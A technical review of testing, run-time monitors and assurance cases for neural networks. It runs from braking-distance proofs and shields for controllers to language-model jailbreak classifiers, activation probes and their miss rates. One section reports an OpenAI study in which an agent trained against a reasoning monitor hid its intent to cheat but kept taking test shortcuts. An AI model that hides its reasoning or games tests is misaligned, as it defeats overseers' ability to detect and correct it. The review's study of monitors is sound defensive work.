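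But the proof only covers properties that engineers can specify in terms of the network's output, such as a limit on the steering angle. It cannot show that the network has detected every pedestrian. A few lines of ordinary code could check the steering limit directly, so the proof is more useful for showing in advance that the network will respect the limit on familiar inputs and that the check will rarely have to intervene.

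### Switching to a verified controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, protects the machine without checking whether the network is right. It pairs a complex controller that engineers cannot verify with a simple one that they can, and switches to the simple one before the complex one can cause harm.

In aviation, the standard ASTM F3269 describes a similar design called run-time assurance. As He and Schumann explain, the standard treats a neural network's outputs as "unassured", even if its inputs are reliable. The monitor is conventional software that engineers certify separately. The fallback is an assured component, but it may offer only restricted operation.

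The main design question is when to switch to the fallback. For example, if the fallback brakes at a constant deceleration b, a car travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a deceleration of 5 m/s², that is 400/10 = 40 metres.

Switching at 40 metres would be too late, because the monitor and the brakes need time to react. In the worst case, the network accelerates during the delay. For a delay of t seconds and an acceleration of a, the switching distance is

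d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b)

With a delay of half a second and an acceleration of 3 m/s², the car travels 10.4 metres before it starts to brake. By then its speed is 21.5 m/s, so it needs another 46.2 metres to stop, for a total of 56.6 metres. A one-second delay would raise the total to 74.4 metres.

The safety proof shows that the car is always in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback can still stop it in time. The car starts in such a state. At each check, the monitor lets the network continue only if the car would still be in a recoverable state at the next opportunity to switch, whatever the network does until then. Otherwise the fallback takes over and stops the car. The car therefore never reaches a state from which a collision is unavoidable. The proof makes no assumption about the network, so it holds even if the network outputs random numbers.

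The guarantee depends on assumptions about the world. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the switching distance rises from 56.6 to 87.4 metres, so a monitor designed for a dry road would switch far too late.

Assumptions about other road users determine whether the system is usable. A car that kept 56.6 metres from the car ahead would leave a gap of nearly three seconds, and other drivers would keep pulling into it. If engineers assume that the car ahead cannot brake harder than 5 m/s², that car also needs at least 40 metres to stop from the same speed, so a gap of 16.6 metres is enough. But the proof then fails if the car ahead hits a wall and stops almost at once.

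### Correcting single actions

A shield checks each action the network proposes and changes only the unsafe ones. Suppose the car from the last example is 56 metres from the obstacle, and each action lasts half a second. Accelerating would leave 45.6 metres, but the car would then need 46.2 metres to stop, so the shield rejects that action. Keeping a constant speed would leave 46 metres, and the car would need only 40 to stop, so the shield can allow that instead of making the car brake at once. A shield can therefore interfere less than switching controllers completely.

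Engineers can build a shield by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. They calculate which actions let the controller avoid every unsafe state, whatever the environment does next. The calculation requires a model of the environment. Cheng and colleagues describe work by Waga and colleagues in which a program learns an approximate model while the network is still training. The shield's protection then depends on how accurate the learned model is.

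In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) combined a shield with conformal prediction. They trained a network to control the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft, which had to be close to a target airspeed at the end of each one-minute run. A simple linear model predicts the next airspeed, and conformal prediction puts an interval around that prediction. Looking six steps ahead, the shield then picks a throttle setting that keeps every speed in the interval within the requirement.

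They tested three versions, with 20 runs for each in every scenario. In the hardest scenario, the aircraft had a different aerodynamic model, a limited throttle, noisy and delayed measurements, and a target speed that changed during the run. It had to stay within 2 per cent of the target for the last five seconds. The figures are the percentages of runs that met the requirement:

| Scenario | Network alone | With a simple limit on throttle changes | With the conformal shield |
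|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mild disturbance | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate disturbance | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Strong disturbance | 60 | 75 | 95 |

The improvement from 60 to 95 per cent is unlikely to be luck. The advantage over the simple limit is less certain, because it is only four runs out of 20. The shield also slowed the aircraft's response. When the target speed changed under normal conditions, the network alone took 2.3 seconds to settle and the shielded version took 6.3.

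The experiment does not support Beirami and Islam's claim that the results show "a strong probabilistic safety guarantee under distribution shift". They calibrated the interval only under normal conditions, so its guarantee does not apply to the disturbed aircraft. They also used an error rate of 30 per cent for each step. If errors at different steps were independent, all six intervals would be correct only 12 per cent of the time. When no throttle setting met the requirement, the shield chose the least bad one, so it had no verified fallback. The shield performed well in the simulations, but these results are test evidence, not a proof.

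### What the proof needs to know

The braking proof depends on a trustworthy measurement of the distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from the perception network and the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor's input shows an empty road. The monitor then calculates, without any error in its own steps, that accelerating is safe.

Existing proofs for neural controllers usually assume this problem is solved. In the benchmarks that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the controller receives the true state of the machine. The network in their cruise-control benchmark takes five numbers, including the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. A small verified network like this could serve as a fallback, but if a camera supplies the distance, the proof applies only if it accounts for the camera system's errors.

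Conformal prediction can bound those errors, but only probabilistically. If the network overestimates distance by at most 3 metres for 95 per cent of images, the switching distance becomes 59.6 metres, and the proof applies to those 95 per cent. A camera that takes ten images a second could still produce a larger error every two seconds. Engineers would need a much lower error rate or a second source of information.

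Independent sensors are usually the better solution. A radar can measure the distance to a solid object without identifying it, and the car can brake without knowing whether the object is a pedestrian. But radar has its own errors, and it cannot read a traffic light. If a task depends on what something means rather than where it is, the monitor may have no trusted measurement to use.

The fallback must also be safe in the situation where it takes over. Stopping is usually safe in a city street but can cause a collision on a motorway, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) lists several options for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centre line. They include dead reckoning, which estimates the aircraft's position from its speed and heading, and stopping and contacting a remote operator.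 Dead reckoning is useful only briefly because its errors accumulate.

The monitor's rules must leave enough time for the fallback to work. One rule in the same paper raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees persists for more than 10 seconds. At a taxiing speed of 5 metres per second, an aircraft that is 10 degrees off course drifts 8.7 metres sideways in 10 seconds. That is acceptable in the middle of a wide runway but not near its edge, so engineers also need a limit on the aircraft's distance from the centre line.

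To choose this limit, He and colleagues simulated runs with different starting positions and headings. Almost none stayed within 30 feet of the centre line, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50 feet. A 30-foot limit would therefore trigger the fallback on nearly every run. A 50-foot limit is reasonable only if the runway is wide enough for the aircraft to recover from that distance.

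He and Schumann add two requirements for the switch. It must not cause a sudden jolt that could damage the aircraft, so their design can phase one controller out gradually. The system must also not keep switching back and forth. Their design can try a second neural network before the conventional fallback. They regard the second network as safe because the monitor has approved it, but that approval covers only what the monitor can check.

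### Evidence from operation

Most published tests of these architectures with neural networks took place in simulators, including those by He and colleagues and by Beirami and Islam. The best operational record belongs to the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots and has flown on F-16s since 2014. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control, rolls it upright and pulls up. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

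Auto GCAS works under favourable conditions. It gets the aircraft's position from its navigation system and the height of the ground from a stored map, so it doesn't need to recognise anything in an image. Its fallback is a single manoeuvre that engineers could test thoroughly. Its success is good evidence that run-time assurance can work, but little evidence that it can work for networks that detect pedestrians.

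### When the monitor and the network fail together

Engineers can multiply a network's error rate by its monitor's miss rate to estimate how often errors go undetected, but only if the monitor does equally well on the images that cause most of the network's errors. Under that condition, if a network is wrong on 0.6 per cent of images and its monitor misses 5 per cent of errors, only 0.03 per cent of images should produce an undetected error.

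Suppose 2 per cent of images are foggy, and fog affects both components:

| | Clear images | Foggy images |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all images | 98 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Network wrong | 0.2 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Errors that the monitor misses | 5 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Undetected errors, as a share of all images | 0.01 per cent | 0.32 per cent |

The network is still wrong on about 0.6 per cent of images overall, but the monitor misses an error on 0.33 per cent of images. That is 11 times the rate a team would expect if it had measured the monitor's recall only in clear weather.

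Activation monitors are especially vulnerable because they use the network's own calculations, which is probably why the one in Dario and colleagues' experiment missed most errors on very noisy runway images. A monitor that uses the same camera as the network has a similar weakness, because dirt or an insect partly covering the lens, a failure that He and colleagues studied, could mislead both. Separate components can also share a gap in their training data, a mistake in the labels or an ODD that leaves out a condition.

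Using different sensors and methods makes shared failures less likely, but engineers cannot assume that the failures are independent, just as they could not for the program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The safest approach is to test the network and monitor as one system, on inputs drawn from the operational profile, and count the network errors that the monitor misses. A zero-failure bound then applies to the combined system without assuming independence, though it requires as many tests as it would for a single component.

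## Applying both methods to language models

A language model reads text and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Coverage criteria and run-time monitors both work on language models in principle, but most of the evidence so far comes from image networks with a narrow task, and language models differ from those in several ways.

### What changes

A runway detector's operational design domain (ODD) can be specified with an approach cone, but nobody has agreed on an ODD for a general-purpose assistant, which accepts any text in dozens of languages. A bank that uses a model only to answer questions about loans can write a narrower ODD, but its customers can still type anything.

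The oracle is also harder to build. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, point out that a question to a language model usually has a range of acceptable answers, which can depend on who is asking. Models also choose words partly at random, so the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. If a prompt leads to a failure in 5 per cent of runs, a tester needs 59 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Metamorphic testing is still useful because it checks a relation between outputs rather than their exact wording.

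Many models now work as agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line over many steps. Huo and colleagues report that agents fixing software often take more than 40 steps, and that a misunderstanding in the first step may show only at the end. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious error, about 33 per cent of 40-step tasks would contain at least one.

Size is another obstacle. Sun and colleagues' digit classifier had 260 hidden neurons, while a language model with 7 billion parameters has hundreds of thousands. At that size, criteria that compare every pair of tests or follow paths through the network become impractical. Even k-multisection coverage is hard to measure, because it requires each neuron's range over the training data, which for a large language model is a sizeable part of the internet.

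A true sample of the operational profile is easier to get for a language model than in aviation, because the provider can run a monitor on real conversations without acting on its alarms. But the statistical bounds require the profile to stay fixed, and it doesn't, because some users are trying to defeat the monitor and will change their behaviour once it is in place.

### Neuron coverage on transformers

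In *Antidote or Placebo?*, the most thorough study of coverage on language models, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied seven criteria to transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The criteria were neuron, k-multisection, boundary and strong-activation coverage; the plain and order-dependent versions of NLC; and causality-aware coverage, which estimates how many connections between neurons the tests show to have a causal effect.

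The paper's introduction mentions five models and four tasks, but its setup section lists six models and six tasks (four classification tasks, translation and summarisation). Most of the results come from BERT, T5 and Llama-2, which have between 110 million and 7 billion parameters. Each neuron has a separate activation for every token, so the researchers averaged its activations over the tokens to get one number per neuron for each text.

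Their first experiment includes a control that many of the image studies lacked. They started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. Both copies had small changes to letters or words, but the "noisy" copy kept its classification and the "erroneous" copy was misclassified. If coverage responds to errors, the erroneous copies should add much more of it. The table gives the increase in percentage points for two types of transformer. Current chat models are mostly decoder-only:

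| Criterion | Decoder-only, noisy | Decoder-only, erroneous | Encoder-only, noisy | Encoder-only, erroneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Ren and colleagues report that texts the model gets wrong raise coverage by an average of 0.32 points more than other texts. (Their text also gives 0.28, and the figures in their table average about 0.23, but the conclusion is the same.) The difference was statistically significant in 16 of 33 configurations, so errors seem to affect the activations, but only very slightly. Nearly all the extra coverage comes from adding new texts, whether or not the model gets them wrong.

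Coverage did better as a measure of variety. The researchers took a tenth of the original texts and restored the set to its original size with slightly altered copies. They also made a larger set of such copies, and expected the original texts to score highest, the larger set next and the smaller set lowest. The scores followed this order in 26 of 33 configurations for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation.

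The second half of that order only tests whether more copies give more coverage, which is little evidence about variety. The comparison between the two sets of equal size is more informative and gives a stronger result. In classification, the original texts scored higher than the copies in 30 of 33 configurations and tied with them at or near full coverage in the other three.

In a similar test, a set with two classes of text was expected to score higher than an equally large set with one class, which was expected to score higher than a set half its size. The scores followed this order in 30 of 33 configurations. As with images, though, a tester can count classes without looking inside the network.

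### Does coverage help to find errors?

Ren and colleagues also ran a fuzzer with and without coverage guidance. It started from 1,000 texts and altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. These are the results for classification:

| Guidance | Misclassified texts out of 10,000 generated |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 |
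| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The abstract gives the gain as 4.56 per cent and the introduction as 3.35 per cent. The results support the first figure, which is the percentage-point difference between 15.89 and 20.45 per cent. In relative terms, the fuzzer with all three criteria found 29 per cent more errors. Plain neuron coverage added 0.15 points, which could easily be chance.

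A gain of 29 per cent would be useful, but the guidance may not account for all of it. The guided fuzzer returns altered texts to the queue and alters them again, while the unguided one appears to alter only the originals. Texts altered several times are more likely to be misclassified, and more likely to have changed in meaning, regardless of why the fuzzer kept them. The comparison also holds the number of texts equal, not the computing time. At its measured rate, the unguided fuzzer would reach 2,045 errors after about 12,900 texts, so the guidance saves time only if it adds less computing time than running 2,900 more texts without it.

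### Counting concepts instead of neurons

Most of what a language model's neurons do has nothing to do with safety. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, therefore measure coverage only along directions in the activations that relate to harmful requests. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model, record the activations in its middle layers, and find the 64 directions in which those activations vary most. The score of a new prompt x on direction j is

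fⱼ(x) = vⱼᵀ(h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the prompt's activations, μ is their average over the 100 prompts and vⱼ is the direction. The simplest of their six criteria is the share of directions on which at least one test scores above a threshold, just like neuron coverage with directions in place of neurons. Others count pairs of directions or clusters of prompts.

Coverage criteria are used here to judge test suites for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Harmless prompts are useless in such a suite, so adding them shouldn't raise its score. On one benchmark of harmful prompts, adding harmless ones raised the average of five neuron-level criteria by 21.6 per cent and the average of Wei and colleagues' criteria by 0.8 per cent. Adding successful jailbreaks raised the two averages by about 10 and 8 per cent, so harmless prompts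 raised the neuron-level average more than successful jailbreaks did.

This is good evidence that the new criteria ignore irrelevant prompts. However, the criteria also depend on the 100 prompts used to find the directions. If none of those prompts are about election fraud, for example, the score may not show that the test suite lacks such prompts too. The same problem occurs when an ODD omits a parameter.

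Tambon and Chenouard (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, measure how well tests for code written by a language model cover the requirements in the prompt. Tests generated using their criterion uncovered over 30 per cent more faults than tests generated using code coverage. However, the criterion is for checking the code the model writes rather than the model itself.

Coverage for agents can be based on something more concrete, the tools they use. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of an agent's available tools that the tests make it use. If the tests trigger three of an agent's ten tools, coverage is 30 per cent. One trivial call to a tool counts as much as a hundred varied ones, so the measure is mainly useful for identifying untested tools.

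An agent also contains ordinary software, which passes the model's requests to tools and decides what to do with the results. Branch coverage works for this software as it does for any program, and current tests score poorly on it. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined the conditions in this software that depend on the model's output. Existing tests exercised both outcomes for 63 of the 165 conditions that handle tool actions, but for only 14 of the 98 that control the agent's overall course. For 62 of those 98, they exercised neither outcome. Such low coverage is a clear warning, but Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough.

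### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

The most common monitor for a language model is another language model that reads the conversation and judges whether it is harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system in detail. Developers at Anthropic built it to stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

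An earlier version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. Some replies are only recognisable as harmful next to the prompt, so the new version uses an exchange classifier, which reads both together and keeps checking as the model writes the reply. Running a separate classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so the final system first runs a check on the model's activations, which takes much less. If the score from this check is above a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

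In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The first stage passed about 5.5 per cent of the traffic to the second, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent overall. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the false-alarm rate was at most 0.05 per cent, far lower than for any of the image monitors. The two-stage design used about a fortieth as much computation as a single exchange classifier.

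The evidence on missed attacks is weaker. Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the earlier version. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time, so the improvement could be due to chance. A zero-failure bound does not apply to this kind of search either, because the testers are not a random sample of future attackers. Nobody in the paid programme found a jailbreak that worked on all the target questions for an intermediate version, but expert testers outside the programme did.

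### Probes on activations

The cheap first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations the protected model has already computed. For activations x, it estimates the probability of harm as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The calculation for each token is thousands of times cheaper than running even a small language model.

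A probe gives a score for every token, and developers have to turn these into one verdict. The simplest way is to average them, but a few high scores barely move an average over a million tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, fixed this by averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest result. They tested the probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, and compared them with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to do the same job. The figures are percentages:

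| | Simple linear probe | Probe with windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed: attacks in very long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed: attacks spread over a conversation | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
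| Missed: attacks rewritten by another model | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The simple probe looks tolerable on short attacks but is useless on long ones, so a probe's recall figure means little unless the kind of input is also reported. The better probe also weights tokens in a more elaborate way, so the windows may not explain all of the improvement. The better probe still missed a quarter to two-fifths of the attacks in the two hardest groups.

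If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then out of a million requests the better probe would catch about 91 of 100 short attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Only 1.3 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. Kramár and colleagues therefore gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times as much weight as the miss rate when they set the threshold. Because each rate is a share of its own group, and ordinary requests far outnumber attacks, this weighting still treats a missed attack as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

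As at Anthropic, the solution was to combine a probe with a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified only the roughly 8 per cent of requests for which the probe's result was uncertain, the combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. Google has deployed probes of this kind.

Combining monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues checked this on about 7,000 exchanges from their testers. Scores from the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than scores from two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. They chose how to weight the scores using the same test data, so the reported gain is somewhat optimistic.

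### Rules over detected concepts

A probe for "harm" doesn't show why it raised an alarm, and engineers must retrain it to change what it detects. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small network to detect 23 simple elements in the model's activations, such as "making a threat", "taxation" or "building trust". Engineers then write rules that combine these elements, much like the rules of an ODD monitor.

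To train the detector, the researchers collected about 300 short texts for each element and asked the model to revise each text while thinking about that element. They recorded the activations as it did so. In operation, the system keeps track of which elements have appeared in the conversation. The rule for scams that impersonate a tax office is

threat AND taxation

The phishing rule raises an alarm only when the model is creating content and is also telling someone to click on something, telling them to hand something over, or dealing with personal information. A conversation about tax returns doesn't set off the alarm, and neither does a threat in a crime story. After an alarm, an engineer can see which elements caused it and at which words.

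Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse. For each they used 100 harmful dialogues and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. The table gives averages for Mistral-7B, an open model. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless dialogues accepted:

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy (per cent) | False alarms (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 96 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 4, a language model that reads the text | 93 | 3 |
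| Classifier trained on activations for each kind of misuse | 92 | 7 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 69 | 0 |

GAVEL's figures imply a recall of about 92 per cent. Its detector was trained on English texts but worked about as well in Spanish and Mandarin. It slowed the model by less than 1 per cent.

GAVEL did worse on ordinary conversations, raising false alarms on 0.8 per cent of the dialogues from one public collection and 8.8 per cent of those from another, UltraChat. If one conversation in 1,000 were misuse and the rest resembled UltraChat, about 1 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test dialogues, which probably made the tests easier than real use and may partly explain why GAVEL did better on them. The rules can also be too broad. The one for election propaganda consists only of "creating content" and "electoral politics", which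 would seem to include a fair summary of a party's manifesto.

Still, the false alarms are easier to deal with than those of an ordinary probe. If the election rule causes most of them and the detector already has an element that separates the two cases, an engineer can tighten the rule in a minute without new training data.

### When the model changes

Every monitor that reads activations depends on the model it was built for, and providers update language models often. To measure the effect of updates, Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes. Repeating this across different layers and training samples gave 2,520 comparisons.

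The updates were of two kinds. Quantisation stores the model's numbers in fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Fine-tuning trains the model further, here by adding a small set of new weights (a technique called LoRA), in some cases on top of a quantised model:

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 5 points | AUROC fell below 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9 per cent of probes | None |
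| Fine-tuning | 43 per cent | 13.75 per cent |
| Fine-tuning a quantised model | 54 per cent | 13.75 per cent |

The damage depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, 57 per cent of the probes for personal information lost at least 5 points, compared with 8 per cent of the probes for requests the model should refuse. AUROC also understates the damage. The typical probe for high-stakes situations lost only 1.4 points of AUROC, but its recall at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent fell by nearly 12 points.

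When a probe loses performance after fine-tuning, nothing in the system's behaviour reveals the loss. The probe keeps producing scores, and a drop in alarms may be mistaken for a good sign. The information is usually still in the activations, but fine-tuning has moved it to a different direction. New probes trained on the updated models regained 98 per cent of the lost performance in the typical case.

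That makes it possible to repair a probe without retraining it. Engineers run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, calculate a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the result. Duan tried this in 216 cases, of which 111 needed repair, and it worked in all 111. The standard for success was lenient (regaining half of the lost AUROC, or getting above 70 per cent), but the probes for personal information, which had degraded most, recovered almost completely.

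The results come from only two small models, and the many comparisons share the same four datasets, so they are weak evidence for a general rule. Retesting the monitors after any fine-tuning, before relying on them again, is still an easy precaution. A classifier that reads only text doesn't have this particular weakness, though it may also encounter new kinds of output after an update.

### Reading the model's reasoning

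Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A person or another language model can read this text and raise an alarm if, for example, the model writes that it will make a test pass without fixing the bug. Image networks produce no comparable text to monitor. An agent's reasoning may also reveal a bad plan before the agent carries it out.

The method works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning, and training can make it less likely to do so. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained an agent on programming tasks and had a second language model look for shortcuts of this kind. The monitor was far more effective when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions. The researchers then penalised the agent in training for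 reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the agent hid its intention but still took shortcuts at a significant rate.

A monitor that relies on the reasoning will raise fewer alarms after such training, so a team that judged progress by counting alarms would overestimate the improvement. The researchers therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure directly on a model's written reasoning.

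Models can leave things out of their reasoning even without such a penalty, so developers also need to check what an agent did. Huo and colleagues note that some newer benchmarks examine the state an agent leaves the system in, such as the files it wrote or the database entries it changed. This evidence is the same whether or not the model mentioned its shortcut.

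## Putting the evidence into an assurance case

A developer who has used all these methods has coverage reports, test results, monitor statistics and perhaps a few proofs, but none of these alone shows that a system is safe enough to use. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim about safety. Engineers state the claim, divide it into subclaims that together imply it, and keep dividing until they can support each subclaim directly with evidence. They also record their assumptions and remaining doubts so that reviewers know what to examine most closely.

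### A case for a runway detector

A hypothetical detector outlines the runway on a cockpit display while a pilot lands in clear daylight. If a monitor raises an alarm, it removes the outline. The top claim is that the display is safe enough to use as an aid on such landings. The developers take this to mean that it shows a misleading outline on fewer than one approach in 1,000, where a misleading outline is one that stays in the wrong place for more than a second. Such a lenient limit makes sense only because the pilot can see the real runway. A system that steered the aircraft by itself would need a far stricter limit.

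The case has five subclaims:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the test approaches are representative of landings in the operational design domain (ODD) | A list of ODD parameters; a comparison of the recorded approaches with the airline's flight records | The list may omit a condition that matters, such as a wet runway |
| Tested performance: the detector and monitor together show a misleading outline on fewer than one approach in 1,000 | 3,000 independent approaches at runways not used in training, with no misleading outline | Labels may be wrong, and the mix of airports may change |
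| Monitoring: the monitor removes the outline when the aircraft leaves the ODD | Tests on both sides of every ODD limit | The aircraft may have no sensor for a condition such as haze |
| Fallback: the pilot can land or abort the landing safely after the outline disappears | Timing measurements; simulator sessions with pilots | Pilots may come to rely on the outline after months of use |
| Implementation: the network on the aircraft behaves like the one the developers tested | The same tests, run again on the aircraft's computer | Rounding may change a few borderline outputs |

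The 3,000 figure comes from the zero-failure bound of 3/n, with each approach counted as one test. A busy airline could record 3,000 approaches in a few weeks, but they would all come from one season, so the developers should spread the recordings over a year. The detector also needs to be much better than the claim to be likely to pass. A detector that misleads on one approach in 2,000 has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure, while one that misleads on one in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance.

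The same recordings show how often the monitor removes a correct outline, which matters because a display that is often blank is little use to a pilot. The monitors in Dario and colleagues' runway experiment together rejected 41 per cent of images, so a display with those monitors might meet the safety claim and still fail as a product.

The subclaims are not independent. If the developers leave wet runways off the ODD list, they will probably record too few wet approaches, the performance test will hardly cover them, and the monitor will have no rule for them. One omission therefore weakens three subclaims, so a reviewer should spend more time on the ODD list than its length suggests.

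### Two ways to break the case

If the developers replaced the 3,000 approaches with a report that their tests activated every neuron in the network, the tested-performance subclaim would have no support, because the report would include neither an error count nor the frequency of each kind of approach. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100 per cent structural coverage of a neural network, since every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. That is true of code coverage, but neuron coverage with a threshold is somewhat harder to satisfy. A coverage report belongs with the evidence about data, as a list of gaps to investigate.

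The other mistake concerns the monitor. Suppose the detector alone would mislead on 2 per cent of approaches, and the monitor caught 96 per cent of errors on a set of blurred images. Multiplying 2 per cent by the 4 per cent that the monitor missed gives 0.8 misleading approaches in 1,000, which seems to meet the limit. But the detector and monitor may fail together, as they did on the foggy images in the earlier example. If half of the detector's errors happen in low sun, where the monitor catches only 60 per cent, the true rate is

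1% × 0.40 + 1% × 0.04 = 0.44%

or 4.4 approaches in 1,000. The tested-performance subclaim is false, even though both of the measurements behind it were accurate. Testing the two components together would have exposed the problem, because 3,000 approaches would have contained about 13 undetected errors.

### A two-step proposal

Testing the detector and monitor as one unit gives a single number for the whole operational design domain. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more detailed method that combines analysis of the whole system with analysis of the network.

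In the system-level step, engineers write the requirements in a formal language similar to signal temporal logic. They then simulate the machine and its surroundings to find which perception errors cause a violation of those requirements. For the runway display, this would show how far off an outline can be, and for how long, before it affects a landing.

In the component-level step, engineers search for failures in the network, use them to improve it, and repeat this until the improvement levels off. Bensalem and colleagues accept that some failures will remain, because large networks are beyond the reach of verifiers and because higher coverage does not guarantee that tests find more faults. Engineers therefore add a run-time monitor and aim for a guarantee of the form

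P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

In words, the error rate is at most ε, with confidence above 1 − δ. For the runway display, ε would be 0.001 and δ would be 0.05.

The proposed monitor uses two sets of activation boxes, one for correct answers and one for errors, as does the monitor by Wu and colleagues. For the guarantee, engineers use the labelled examples in each box to calculate a bound on its error rate, and they estimate how likely a new input is to fall inside the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the bounds with this estimate to future work.

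That gap matters, because the obvious way to fill it is very wasteful. Suppose a share wᵢ of inputs falls in accepted box i, and the error rate there is at most eᵢ. Undetected errors then make up at most the sum of all the wᵢeᵢ. But the sum is valid only if every bound holds at the same time. With 100 boxes and the simplest correction, 95 per cent confidence overall requires 99.95 per cent confidence for each box, which raises the zero-failure bound from 3 to 7.6 divided by the number of tests. If n tests fall in the boxes in proportion to use, box i gets wᵢn of them and contributes

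wᵢ × 7.6/(wᵢn) = 7.6/n

so 100 boxes give 760/n. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take 760,000 clean tests instead of 3,000. Engineers can avoid this by treating the boxes as strata, which brings the bound back to 3/n. That is exactly what they would get by ignoring the boxes, so the boxes help to decide which outputs to reject but add no statistical strength.

The calculated error rate in a box also depends on the formula used. Bensalem and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value, as one option. For 1,000 examples with no errors, it gives a bound of 3.9 per cent, while the zero-failure formula gives 0.3 per cent.

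The reasoning can also be circular. Engineers draw the accepted boxes around answers they already know to be correct, so even a bad network will make few errors on those examples, and with enough small boxes it would make none. The bounds are valid only for fresh labelled examples collected after the boxes are final, although the paper refers simply to the known points in each box.

Bensalem and colleagues exclude from the guarantee any box that contains both correct answers and errors. For the guarantee to cover every input the system accepts, the system would have to reject inputs that fall in those boxes or outside every box. They acknowledge that a monitor that rejects everything would be perfectly safe but useless. The paper reports no experiment, so it does not show how much of a real network's output the system would accept.

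The proposal does account for correlated failures. Bensalem and colleagues argue that an overall error rate for the network is enough only if its failures are unrelated to those of other components. Otherwise, engineers need a bound for the particular input the system is processing, which the proposal would base on the network's local robustness. This distinction is right, but local robustness does not show that the network's answer is correct, so that still has to be shown separately.

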